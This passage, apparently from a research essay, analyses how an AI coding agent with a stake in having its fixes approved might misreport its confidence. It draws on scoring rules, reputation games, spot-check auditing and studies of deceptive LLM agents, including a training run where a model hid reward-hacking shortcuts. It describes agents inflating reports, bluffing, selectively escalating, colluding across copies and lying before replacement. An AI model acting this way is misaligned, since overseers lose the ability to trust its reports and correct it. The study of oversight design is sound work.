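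Some experiments support this. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught a model an escalation rule, and the model also applied it to film choices, which weren't in its training, but it had nothing to gain from breaking the rule there. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) is more relevant because it tests customer-service agents that have an incentive to deny customers something they are entitled to, after confirming that the agent knows about the entitlement. Fine-tuning for honesty reduced the lying, so training can improve candour even when an agent has an incentive to lie.

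*Think Before You Lie* (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty required steadily larger sacrifices. Models that reasoned before answering were more likely to recommend the honest option, and the likelihood rose with the length of their reasoning. The paper suggests that deceptive answers are less stable, so further reasoning tends to lead models away from them. This is some evidence against the worry that an agent which thinks further ahead will be less open. But recommending honesty in a dilemma is easier than being honest about a change that the agent's training has pushed it to make.

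A mild preference for honesty matters most when the agent has little else at stake. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, analyses senders who care almost entirely about what the receiver does, regardless of the facts, and only slightly about lying or about the receiver's welfare. With two possible states, either slight concern can sustain communication that would otherwise break down. With more states this sometimes fails, and concern for the receiver can even prevent communication. In routine cases, a slight dislike of lying may be enough to keep the agent honest, since it gains little by lying. In the 12 consequential cases, the same dislike has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by avoiding review, and its record in routine cases doesn't show how strong that dislike is.

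## Can rewarding accuracy make the reports honest?

If a slight dislike of lying isn't enough to keep the agent honest, the principal can try to deter lying. She waits to see whether each fix works, then rewards or penalises the agent according to how close its reported confidence was to the outcome.

Only some ways of rewarding accuracy encourage honest reports. Suppose the agent's penalty is the absolute difference between its report and the outcome, with a working fix counted as 1 and a failed one as 0. If its fix has a 60% chance of working, the agent's expected penalty is 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 for reporting 1, so it would learn to claim certainty.

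A proper scoring rule rewards forecasts so that a forecaster's expected reward is highest when it reports the probability it actually believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that always paying an expert $5 is also proper, but gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

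### Why squaring the error works

The Brier score takes the square of the difference. An agent that reports r loses (1 − r)² if the fix works and r² if it fails. If the true probability is p, its expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, and the agent can't change it. The first term is the agent's loss from misreporting, which is zero only when r = p. An agent whose fix has a 60% chance of working loses an extra 0.04 on average by reporting 0.8, but only an extra 0.0001 by reporting 0.61, so small exaggerations are barely penalized.

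Many other rules are strictly proper, and each corresponds to a curve that bends upwards over the probabilities from 0 to 1. The agent's report corresponds to a point on the curve, and its expected score is the height of the tangent at that point, measured at the true probability. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except where they touch, so the agent does best by reporting its true probability. The curve p² gives the Brier score. The logarithmic score, which is ln r after a success and ln(1 − r) after a failure, comes from a steeper curve.

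### What a stake in approval does to the score

This proof assumes that the agent cares only about its score. Suppose the engineer also uses the report to decide whether to review the fix, and the agent wants approval no matter how poor the fix is. Let s be the agent's stake in approval, measured in units of Brier loss. At s = 1, the agent would value approval as much as the difference between a perfect forecast and a completely wrong one.

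If s = 0.04 and the approval threshold is 0.75, an agent with a fix that has a 60% chance of working loses 0.0225 by reporting 0.75 and gains 0.04 from the approval, so it inflates its report. It does the same for every fix with a chance of working between 0.55 and 0.75, because it loses less than 0.04 by reporting 0.75.

The score still helps, because without it this agent would have claimed 0.75 for everything. For the weaker agent, whose chances are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the engineer's expected loss is 0.955 per fix, compared with 0.875 under honest reporting and 1 if she reviews everything. At s = 0.0625, the agent inflates its reports for every fix with a chance above 0.5, and she gains nothing from using them.

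### Charging the agent for what it wants

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies how to remove an expert's incentive to misreport. In one example, a mayor asks a forecaster for the probability of rain before she decides whether to hold a ceremony in the town park or a private banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he would like to exaggerate the chance of rain.

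The mayor can use what Boutilier calls a compensation rule. She gives the forecaster a proper score and subtracts whatever he gains from her decision. His total payoff is then the proper score alone, so honest reporting is again his best strategy. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form. For the coding agent, the rule subtracts 0.04 from its score each time the engineer lets it merge a fix without review.

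The mayor doesn't have to reveal her cutoff. She can announce the score and promise to deduct the value of whichever decision she makes, as long as the forecaster can verify that decision afterwards. If she kept the cutoff secret but deducted nothing, he would be less sure how much to exaggerate but would still have some incentive to.

The charge can make the forecaster worse off than if he had stayed out. To ensure that he takes part whatever he thinks the mayor would do without him, she may have to offer him as much as the largest difference between his payoffs from any two of her decisions. This is cheap if his stake is small compared with hers. An employer can instead require the forecast.

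A harder problem is that the principal has to know the stake. Suppose the engineer charges 0.04 for approval, but approval is worth 0.05 to the agent. The remaining 0.01 is enough for the agent to overstate its confidence by up to 0.1, so she approves every fix in which its actual confidence is above 0.65. If approval is worth only 0.03, the agent avoids the charge by understating its confidence in fixes between 0.75 and 0.85, so that they get reviewed.

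In both cases her expected loss rises only from 0.875 to 0.895. The agent misreports only fixes close to the threshold, where she hardly minds which decision she makes. Boutilier proves more generally that if the principal knows each of the expert's payoffs to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the principal takes her estimates from the same point in every range. He also bounds the size of the misreport, and a more sharply curved score tightens that bound. He therefore suggests making the score curve most sharply near the cutoffs where a wrong decision would hurt the principal most.

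The bounds are only as accurate as the estimate of the stake. If the engineer underestimates the stake by 0.0625 or more, she again does no better than if she reviewed everything.

### Why the best approval rule invites inflation

Some agents can't pay a charge. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) consider a principal who must accept the existing score, perhaps because training has already fixed it, and can choose only how approval depends on the report.

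The agent loses almost nothing by exaggerating slightly, because (r − p)² is flat around the honest report. If a slightly higher report slightly raises the chance of approval, the agent gains by exaggerating at least a little. The principal could make approval rise steadily with the report, for example by approving a fix reported at 0.6 with a probability of 0.6. With s = 0.09, the agent would then overstate its confidence in every fix by 0.045, except near the top of the scale, where it has no room. The principal could subtract 0.045 to recover the agent's true confidence.

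But that rule would approve nearly a quarter of the fixes with a 20% chance of working, and still review about one in 18 of those with a 90% chance. To make the right decision each time, she must approve everything above her threshold and nothing below it. Using the reports this way makes them dishonest, because the agent can gain a lot by moving its report across a narrow range. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a rule with a steady slope is never the best one for the principal when her threshold divides the agent's cases and the stake isn't too large.

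### Raising the bar

The agent's overstatement is predictable, so the person approving its reports can allow for it. In Lovén and Tarkoma's example, the true threshold is 0.4 and the stake is 0.09. If she approves every report of 0.4 or more, the agent gains by overstating its confidence by up to 0.3, so she approves cases where its actual confidence is as low as about 0.1. They therefore raise the threshold for reports to 0.7, which offsets the overstatement.

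| True chance | Cost of claiming 0.7 | What the agent reports | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.1600 | 0.30 | review |
| 0.39 | 0.0961 | 0.39 | review |
| 0.41 | 0.0841 | 0.70 | approve |
| 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0.70 | approve |
| 0.85 | no need to claim it | 0.85 | approve |

At a true chance of 0.4, claiming 0.7 lowers the agent's expected accuracy reward by (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09, which equals the value of approval to the agent. Below 0.4, the agent would lose more from this lie than it would gain from approval. The principal therefore approves exactly the fixes she would approve if she could see the true probabilities.

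Under the Brier score, the right bar is the threshold plus the square root of the stake. For the login fixes, with a threshold of 0.75 and a stake of 0.04, the bar is 0.95, and her expected loss returns to 0.875. Raising the bar to 0.95 achieved nothing when the agent faced no penalty for misreporting, but here the penalty grows as its report moves further from its true confidence.

The bar doesn't depend on how good the agent's fixes are in general. The engineer can therefore keep the same bar after an update that makes the agent more or less capable, as long as the agent's stake and the weight on accuracy don't change.

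She doesn't need a sudden cutoff either. In the 0.4 example, she could approve nothing below 0.55, raise the chance of approval in a straight line from there to certainty at 0.7, and still make the right decision every time. With a gentler slope she makes some mistakes, but if the slope is only slightly too gentle they do very little harm, because they affect only fixes near the threshold.

The reports stay inflated. If all chances are equally likely, the fixes reported at exactly 0.7 work 55% of the time. This doesn't matter to a principal who only decides whether to approve or review, but it does if somebody else reads the numbers, such as Lovén and Tarkoma's examples of a clinician who relies on a triage score and an insurer who sets a premium. It would also confuse an engineer who ran a calibration test on the log, because the agent would fail the test while responding to her rule exactly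 as expected. Boutilier's charge leads to the same approvals with honest numbers, but only if the agent has something she can charge.

### Actions that must almost never fail

No report can be higher than 1, so neither can the bar. Under the Brier score, the method therefore works only if

s ≤ (1 − threshold)².

The limit is the square of the ratio of a review's cost to a failure's cost, so it shrinks quickly as failures become more serious.

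| Cost of a failure, in reviews | Threshold | Largest stake the method can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.000001 |

At a threshold of 0.99, accuracy has to matter 10,000 times as much to the agent as approval does. If the stake is 0.09, as in Lovén and Tarkoma's example, the agent claims certainty for every fix whose chance of success is above 0.7. If all chances of success are equally likely, 15% of those fixes fail. Each failure is as bad for the engineer as doing 100 reviews, so approving one of these fixes is as bad, on average, as doing 15. She would do far better to ignore the agent and review each fix once.

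She could approve only a random share of the reports of certainty, which makes a false claim less valuable. Lovén and Tarkoma calculate how large that share can be without giving the agent a reason to report certainty about fixes below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75 and a stake of 0.09, she can approve 69% of the reports. With a threshold of 0.99, she can approve one in 900, which is almost the same as reviewing everything.

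The log score has no such limit, because its penalty for a failure grows without bound as the report approaches 1. However small the agent's stake in accuracy, some reports are so high that an agent just below the threshold would expect to lose more by making them than it would gain from approval. But the reports needed for approval become absurd. If approval is worth 0.09 on the log scale and the threshold is 0.99, the agent must claim a chance of failure below about one in two million to be approved.

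The underlying problem affects every proper score. A fix that is 99% likely to work fails only once in a hundred times, so the expected penalty for exaggerating offsets the value of approval only if the penalty after a failure rises by at least 100 times that value. A bounded score may not allow a penalty that large, and few principals could impose one. Rewarding accuracy therefore works least well for the actions where a hidden doubt would do the most damage.

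### What else the principal needs

She needs to know the agent's stake to use either the charge or the raised bar, and a single figure may not be enough because the stake can vary from case to case. Suppose she sets the bar at 0.95 for the login fixes, where s = 0.04, and the agent also has a database migration with a 50% chance of working. Claiming 0.95 for the migration lowers the agent's expected accuracy reward by 0.2025. If the agent values approval of the migration just over five times as much as approval of a routine fix, it will accept that loss and merge the migration. The bar would then screen routine fixes perfectly but let selective escalation through, and she can't set a higher bar for consequential changes unless she can recognise them.

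She also has to observe the outcomes. In the login example a review catches every fault, so she learns the outcome either way. In practice she might rewrite a doubtful fix and never find out whether the original would have worked. If she scores only the fixes that the agent merges, it can avoid a bad score by escalating. With s = 0.04, an honest report on a fix that is 90% likely to work has an expected Brier loss of 0.09, so the agent would rather escalate it and merge only fixes that are more than about 96% likely to work.

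This problem arises even for an expert with no stake in the decision. Chen and colleagues, following a point that Othman and Sandholm made in 2010, describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. A prediction market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. After the last expert reports, the company will choose whichever option looks more likely to make a profit. It pays that expert for improving the forecast, but only for the option it chooses, since it never sees how the other would have turned out.

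She agrees with the market about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. That payment is her only reason for steering the company to the worse investment.

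Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honesty require the company to choose every option with some positive probability, however bad it looks. The engineer would therefore sometimes have to merge a fix she expects to fail. If she did this one time in a hundred and multiplied the agent's scores in those cases by a hundred, the agent's expected score would be the same as if she observed every outcome. This would be safe in a test environment but not on the customer database.

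They also consider asking for a recommendation instead of a prediction. A company that maximises expected profit could pay the expert a share of the profit, and she would recommend the better option without the company having to choose at random. This works because their experts don't care which option the company chooses, so it wouldn't be enough for an agent with a stake in approval.

Even when outcomes are visible, the score covers only what the log records. An agent could honestly report 99% confidence in a change while hiding from the engineer that the change widens the agent's own access to customer data.

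Lastly, the raised bar works only if the principal sticks to it. In the 0.4 example, she has to refuse every report between 0.4 and 0.7, even though a fix with a true chance of 0.6 is well worth approving. If she starts approving reports of 0.6, the agent can get fixes approved with true chances as low as 0.3.

### Scores as training rewards

A language model's developer can use a proper score as the reward in training, instead of a payment. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues did this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) with GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has released. They wrote 8,041 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election, and gave the model only information from before the event. The model produced eight forecasts for each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.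 The researchers left out two common features of this training method because those features would have mixed other incentives into the score.

They trained five versions, each with a different strictly proper scoring rule, and tested them on 965 held-out questions. The average Brier loss was 0.186 before training and 0.165 for the version trained on the Brier score. Always giving the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.204, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage over that forecast. The usual measure of the gap between stated and observed frequencies fell from 0.110 to 0.043 for the version trained on the log score.

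The choice of scoring rule mattered more than the theory suggests. All five rules reward honesty, but one that puts most of its weight on probabilities near 0.5 reduced the gap only to 0.095. The researchers also kept every forecast between 0.001 and 0.999 for numerical stability, which capped the log score's otherwise unlimited penalty. With this cap, the largest stake the log score could offset at a threshold of 0.99 would be about 0.014.

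These results show that training on a proper score can make a model's probabilities considerably more accurate, but not whether the training keeps a model honest when the model has something to gain, since here it gained nothing from giving a high probability.

A developer could add the missing incentive by having the training environment approve or review actions based on the model's reports. If approval made it easier to earn the reward for finishing a task, the model would have a stake in the decision, and training would teach it to inflate its reports. Lovén and Tarkoma note that the developer can reduce the inflation by giving accuracy more weight. Boutilier's charge is also more practical here than with an outside expert. The developer wrote both rewards, so she can work out how much approval adds to the model's reward and subtract that amount. But the charge covers only the stake that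 comes from these rewards, so it wouldn't offset a desire for wider access that the model had acquired for some other reason.

It also matters whether the developer checks the model's statements against what happened. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

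The model kept taking shortcuts. Signs of them in its solutions became 26% more common, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the shortcuts themselves increased by as much, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. This was a small run and not part of any production model.

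A proper score wouldn't have created quite the same incentive, because it depends on the outcome and a model can't improve it by not reporting a doubt. But a developer who penalised every request for review, justified or not, would repeat Google's accident with confidence reports.

Once the model is deployed, nobody adjusts it after each report, and its stake may be larger than any it met in training. If training gave it a general habit of stating its true probability, the habit may continue without the reward. If it learned to be accurate only when a score seems to depend on it, its reports are cheap talk again. Both models would do equally well in training, and both would do well on held-out questions like those of Turtel and colleagues. The engineer can keep scoring the deployed model's reports, but the score gives it a reason to be honest only if it cares about something she will decide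 based on that score.

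## Does the wish to be trusted later keep reports honest?

The engineer will use the agent's record to decide whether to believe its next report. If the agent wants to be believed later, that may be enough to keep it honest now, without any scores or charges.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a principal who doesn't know whether her agent is a friend, who shares her goals, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The agent can't prove it is a friend by saying so, but it can become credible by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information. An enemy can build the same reputation, and Sobel also describes when it benefits from using that reputation to deceive her.

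### When an enemy tells the truth

Suppose each matter the agent reports on has a size, x. The principal gains x if she follows a true report, loses x if she follows a false one, and gets nothing if she ignores the agent. An enemy agent's payoffs are the reverse. She can't work out the right answer from a lie, because there are many wrong answers. She finds out afterwards whether the report was true, and since friends never make mistakes in this example, one false report shows that the agent is an enemy.

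Suppose there are four matters, of sizes 1, 1, 1 and 10, and she is 90% sure that the agent is a friend. An enemy that lies about the first matter gains 1 and loses her trust for good. If it tells the truth about the first three, it loses 3 but then gains 10 by lying about the last, for a total of 7. If the large matter comes second, the enemy tells the truth once and then lies, for a total of 9. On a matter of size x, the enemy gains x by lying and loses x by telling the truth, so it lies as soon as the difference, 2x, exceeds the value of continued trust.

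The principal can know all this and still be right to listen, since she expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on the matter of size 10. However, she learned nothing about the agent from the three true reports before it, because a friend and an enemy would both have sent them.

Early honesty is more informative when she starts out suspicious. Suppose she thinks there is only a 40% chance that the agent is a friend, and the agent reports first on a matter of size 1 and then on one of size 10. She won't follow the second report unless her estimate reaches 50%. If enemies always told the truth about the small matter, her estimate would stay at 40% and their honesty would gain them nothing. If they always lied about it, a true report would prove the agent was a friend, so an enemy would do better to send one. In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth about the small matter two-thirds of the time.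 Because some enemies lie, a true report raises her estimate to exactly 50%, and she then follows the second report a fifth of the time.

One precaution is to start a new agent on small matters. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses how the stakes change over time when one side can choose how important each decision is. In this model the decision-maker, rather than the agent, may have a hidden bias, but she faces the same choice between behaving well and exploiting trust. If the possible bias is large and her initial reputation is bad enough, the best arrangement starts with small stakes and raises them. With two decisions and a bias as large as the gap between the two possible states, the second decision has to be four times as important as the first to make good behaviour worthwhile. Doubling the bias raises this to 16 times. Gradual promotion can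 therefore produce honest reports early on, but it also puts the most important decision last, when a biased party no longer has a reason to protect its reputation.

### Honest agents that hide good news

In Sobel's model, the friend always tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, lets the friend choose whether to be truthful, and finds that she may lie to avoid looking like an enemy.

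One of Morris's examples is an investor who asks an adviser how much of a risky asset to buy. A good adviser wants what is best for the investor, while a bad one has surplus stock to sell and always wants the investor to buy more. Suppose the adviser's information is right three quarters of the time, the investor thinks good and bad advisers are equally likely, and a bad adviser always says "buy". Morris's formulas then give the following beliefs.

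| Advice | How the asset does | Chance that the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | well | 43% |
| Buy | badly | 20% |
| Don't buy | either | 100% |

Recommending the asset lowers the adviser's reputation below 50% even when she turns out to be right. A good adviser with good news must therefore choose between helping the investor now and having more influence later. In this example, she tells the truth unless the later decision matters to her more than about 12 times as much as the present one. She has no selfish motive for lying, since she only wants the investor to follow her good advice in future.

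Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough, the first report conveys no information. As good advisers say "don't buy" more often, a recommendation to buy does more damage to an adviser's reputation, and eventually bad advisers stop making it too. A longer relationship doesn't necessarily help. Morris gives an infinitely repeated example in which communication fails even though the good adviser is extremely patient and the bad one extremely impatient.

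For the coding agent, "buy" corresponds to a report of high confidence. An agent that shares the engineer's goals might understate its confidence in a sound fix so that she doesn't mistake it for an agent that wants everything merged. She would then waste time on reviews and learn less from its reports. With hundreds of fixes still to come, the later fixes could easily matter 12 times as much as the current one.

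Morris's result depends on the suspected bias having a known direction. If the adviser might be Sobel's enemy, who wants the investor to be wrong, telling the truth doesn't hurt her reputation. The result also depends on the adviser's information being imperfect. If she always knew the truth, the investor could treat any wrong report as proof of bias, and an adviser who cared enough about the future would never risk one. Both conditions seem likely to hold for coding agents, because engineers mostly worry about a bias towards approval, and an honest 90% report is followed by a failure one time in ten.

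Concern for reputation has benefits too. A bad adviser may lie less, and the investor may learn which kind of adviser he has. Morris finds that these benefits outweigh the harm from good advisers' lies in some cases but not in others.

### The Confidence Game

An agent that fails at a task may have lied about its confidence, lacked ability, or been unlucky. Arghal and colleagues model a user who has to consider all three. She can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay an agent a fee that burdens her less than the effort would. The agent is either honest or strategic, and either more or less able. It knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. A strategic agent wants only the fees, which it gets whether or not it succeeds. The user sees how well the agent does only if she delegates.

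The game has two rounds. When the researchers had a language model play the agent, they set easy tasks to succeed 85% of the time and hard ones 15%. The user should delegate when the chance of success is above 60%. Tasks are easy for a more able agent 80% of the time and for a less able one 20% of the time. Suppose the user initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be either type.

In the last round, a strategic agent claims high confidence whatever the task, because it has no later fee to protect. With these numbers, the user delegates after a high report only if she thinks the agent is at least 44% likely to be honest.

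Full honesty is not an equilibrium in either round, even though the agent has a second fee to protect in the first. Suppose the agent were honest in the first round and the user knew this. She would attribute any failure after a high report to bad luck, so an agent with a hard task could report high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation. If it reported low confidence, it would lose the fee, and her estimate of the chance that it is able would fall from 50% to 20%, because less able agents have more hard tasks.

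### How much bluffing a reputation can survive

How much a strategic agent bluffs depends on what would happen to its reputation if such agents always reported high confidence. Arghal and colleagues distinguish three situations.

An agent with a strong reputation can fail and still be trusted with the next task. If the user is 90% sure that the agent is honest, and it fails after reporting high confidence, she becomes 57% sure, which is still enough for her to delegate again. The agent risks nothing by bluffing, so it bluffs on every hard task.

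When an agent's reputation is fragile, one failure can end delegation. If the principal is initially 60% sure that the agent is honest, a failure lowers this to 18% and she stops delegating. A success also lowers it slightly, to 56%, because strategic agents send more high reports than honest ones. But she keeps delegating because the success raises the probability that the agent is able from 50% to 76%.

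If she already thinks an agent is less able, it loses her trust by reporting high confidence. Suppose she is 88% sure that the agent is honest and 99% sure that it is less able. An honest agent of this kind would rarely report high confidence, so even if the task succeeds, her belief in its honesty falls to 81%. She would need to be about 84% sure to trust such a weak agent again.

With a fragile reputation, an agent that bluffs on a hard task earns the current fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. It therefore bluffs on every hard task if the current fee is worth more to it than 0.85 of the next. The 0.85 is the chance that a hard task fails, so bluffing is more tempting when hard tasks have a 50% chance of success than when they have a 15% chance. With an exposed reputation, the agent loses the next fee whether or not the task succeeds, so it bluffs every time only if the current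 fee is worth more than the next.

An agent that cares more about the future still bluffs on some hard tasks. If it never did, the user would again blame failures on bad luck, and bluffing would be safe. The formulas give these rates for an agent whose current fee is worth less than 0.85 times the next one.

| User's belief that the agent is honest | Share of hard tasks on which a strategic agent bluffs |
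|---|---|
| 50% | 65% |
| 60% | 47% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 100% |

The more the user believes in the agent's honesty, the more readily she blames a failure on bad luck. When her belief is above about two thirds, increasing it therefore lets strategic agents bluff more often before one failure costs them her trust.

Below two thirds, the pattern reverses for a different reason. She learns from a low report that the task was hard, which makes the agent look less able. She will trust it next time only if the report also makes it look honest enough to make up for this. A low report is a stronger sign of honesty when strategic agents bluff more often, so they have to bluff more when she trusted the agent less at first.

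Making the agent more patient changes the user's response but doesn't reduce these rates. At 70% or 80%, for example, she forgives some failures, and she forgives more often the more the agent values the next fee. In this example, the wish to be trusted later at best cuts bluffing to somewhat less than a third of hard tasks.

### When the agent understates its confidence

A strategic agent might also want to hide its failures by getting the user not to delegate to it. Arghal and colleagues find equilibria in which the agent reports low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones. The user treats low confidence as the better sign and delegates only after a low report.

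A high-confidence report can be a worse sign that a task is easy than a low-confidence report only if the person receiving it thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest. Let h be the probability she assigns to the agent being honest. Honest agents report high confidence on all easy tasks, so she expects at least a share h of easy tasks to get a high report. Only strategic agents report high confidence on hard tasks, so she expects at most a share 1 − h of hard tasks to get one. For a high report to be the worse sign, hard tasks must get one more often than easy tasks do, which requires 1 − h to be larger than h.

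In one example, the user thinks there is a 15% chance that the agent is honest. A strategic agent reports low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on 30% of hard ones. The user delegates five times in six after a low report and never after a high one. A user and an agent seem unlikely to arrive at such a convention, so overstated confidence seems the more realistic worry.

Morris's reason for understating confidence doesn't arise in this model, because its honest agents always report truthfully. If they could choose what to report, they might well be tempted to understate their confidence, as his good adviser is. When strategic agents bluff on every hard task, a low report proves that its sender is honest, so an honest agent with an easy task could gain the user's trust by reporting low confidence and giving up one fee.

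### If there is no last round

A known last round can undermine reputation in all the earlier ones. If everyone knows the agent is strategic, it will bluff in the last round, so the user ignores it there. The agent then has no reputation to protect in the round before, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, noted that reputation disappears from some formal analyses of finite games in this way, and showed that a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs can restore it. Sobel and Arghal's group both include such uncertainty, since the agent might be a friend or honest.

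Arghal and colleagues suggest treating the last round of their two-round game as a stand-in for everything after the present task. This makes the game less artificial, but it doesn't cover relationships in which the principal can keep threatening to stop listening.

The weaker coding agent gets a quarter of its fixes merged when its reports are honest and none when the engineer ignores them. If she stops listening after she catches a lie, the agent loses an average of 0.25 approvals per later fix. If it gives each fix 95% of the weight of the one before, the total loss is 0.25 × 19 = 4.75 approvals. A lie gains it one approval, so it stays honest if she is sure to catch the lie. If she catches only one lie in five, the expected loss is 0.95 approvals, and the agent does better by lying. If a single change is worth five approvals to the agent, it does better by lying even if she is sure to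 catch it.

*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2026) studies repeated advice with no fixed end, where each side can observe the other's whole strategy after every round. The adviser therefore can't lie unnoticed, and the threat of being ignored forever can keep the adviser completely honest. The decision-maker can then do as well as if she had all the adviser's information.

They show that much the same holds if the two sides see only the true state, the message and the decision. But in the coding example, the true state is the fix's chance of working, which the engineer never sees. She sees only whether the fix worked, so she can't tell a bluff from an honest mistake in a single case.

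The threat is also hard to believe. The engineer loses 0.125 per fix by ignoring the weaker agent, so after she catches a lie, both sides would prefer to start again. If the agent expects this, the threat won't deter it. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that once the two sides can renegotiate, the decision-maker can't get close to her best outcome.

She can still get honest reports by compromising. In their version with two possible decisions, the adviser tells the truth and the decision-maker sometimes gives it what it wants anyway. The engineer would occasionally approve a fix that the agent admits is weak. After a lie, she would keep listening but sometimes review a fix that didn't need it, which punishes the agent while still using some of its information. In their version of Crawford and Sobel's model, a more biased adviser leaves the decision-maker worse off, but always better off than if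 she ignored it.

Arghal's group also rules out threats that both sides would want to abandon in the last round. They show that without this restriction, honest first-round reporting can be an equilibrium, although the agent then earns the same from every report and so has no positive reason to be honest.

### Users who look ahead and agents that want more than fees

The user in the Confidence Game considers only the current task. A user who looked further ahead would sometimes delegate just to learn about the agent, which would give the agent fewer ways to hide its failures. She might also accept a loss now to make bluffing less attractive later.

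The model also simplifies the agent's motive. If the agent cared whether the task succeeded, bluffing on a hard task would be less attractive. But an agent that cares only about its fee values every task equally, so it never meets the unusually important task that the enemy in Sobel's model waits for. Suppose an agent with a fragile reputation normally values the current fee a tenth as much as all its later fees combined. That ratio is far below the threshold of 0.85, but a task worth nine times the usual fee would raise it to 0.9, and the agent would bluff.

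### Acts that can't be undone

Losing trust hurts an agent only if it still needs to be trusted, so concern for its reputation can't deter an act that ends that need. An agent that wants permanent access to the customer database has no reason to protect its record once it has that access. If the engineer can't take the access back, it doesn't help her to stop listening to the agent.

She can't rely on the agent's past honesty for such decisions either. Suppose an enemy would propose a harmful change, as bad for her as doing 1,000 reviews, and a friend would propose a safe one. She should approve the change without review only if she is more than 99.9% sure that the agent is a friend. Honest reports that an enemy would also have made can't make her any surer of that.

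### Many copies with one reputation

Companies may run thousands of copies of the same model. Arghal and colleagues point out that the user in the Confidence Game can also represent a large population of anonymous users who share the same public information. If customers pool what they learn, one copy's lie can reduce trust in every copy. With 1,000 copies like the weaker coding agent, a lie that gets them all ignored would lose them 4,750 approvals in total, instead of the 4.75 a single copy would lose.

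This deters a copy only if it cares what happens to the others. A copy that cares only about its own approvals still compares one approval now with 4.75 later. If its lie only slightly reduces trust in the model, that copy loses much less and gains by lying. The effect is similar when customers keep their failures to themselves, because each lie then damages only a small part of the shared reputation.

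Copies that do care about each other could also exploit people's trust together. If all 1,000 lied on the same day, they would gain 1,000 approvals and lose 4,750, the same ratio as for a single copy. A single change worth five approvals to each copy would therefore be enough to make them all lie, and the first failures might appear only after every copy had lied.

A model's reputation may also stop mattering on a known date. If the developer plans to replace the model next month and customers will judge the new version afresh, the old version's final weeks are a last round, with no future trust to protect. If the reputation carries over to the new version, the old one has a reason to stay honest only if its goals depend on how customers treat its successor.

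## Can spot checks keep the reports honest?

A model in its last month of service has no reputation left to protect, but the engineer can still check its work. She can pick some of its reports at random, investigate them, and penalise the agent for any that are false. Misreporting then doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from misreporting.

The penalty is everything the agent loses when the person checking its reports catches a lie, including the approval it got by lying. If she catches one lie in ten, the penalty has to be at least ten times the gain to deter lying.

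### Why the checks should be random

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied what two parties can agree on when only one of them sees the outcome and verifying it is expensive. For example, an investor may fund a firm whose profit only the firm knows. If the firm's payment depended on unaudited reports, it would always report whichever profit led to the lowest payment. So the firm must owe a fixed sum whenever it isn't audited, and can pay less only if it is. The resulting contract looks like an ordinary loan, where the firm pays the same amount in every good year and is audited when it goes bankrupt.

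The investor audits the firm when it reports "we did badly", because that is the claim that would benefit the firm. The coding agent benefits from claiming "I'm sure", but if the engineer verified every such claim, she would review every change she had hoped to skip. Townsend shows with a two-outcome example that random audits can do better than a fixed rule, because the threat of an audit keeps the firm honest and the investor can skip most of the audits. If the penalty for lying could be unlimited, the investor would hardly ever need to audit.

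The selective agent described earlier makes 1,000 decisions and does not escalate 902 of them. These include 12 consequential changes that it reports as 95% likely to work, although each has only a 50% chance. Suppose for now that a check always exposes a false report. If the engineer checks 50 of the 902 at random, she finds at least one of the 12 about half the time. Each false report has a 5.5% chance of detection, so the penalty has to be about 18 times the gain to deter misreporting.

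If the checks don't deter the agent, they are a poor use of her time. Fifty checks prevent a third of a failure on average, the same rate per review as checking all 902, so they are worthwhile only if a consequential failure is at least as bad as doing about 150 reviews. If the checks do deter the agent, it escalates the 12 changes instead. She then does 50 checks and 12 extra reviews and avoids six failures, which is worthwhile if a failure is at least as bad as doing about ten reviews.

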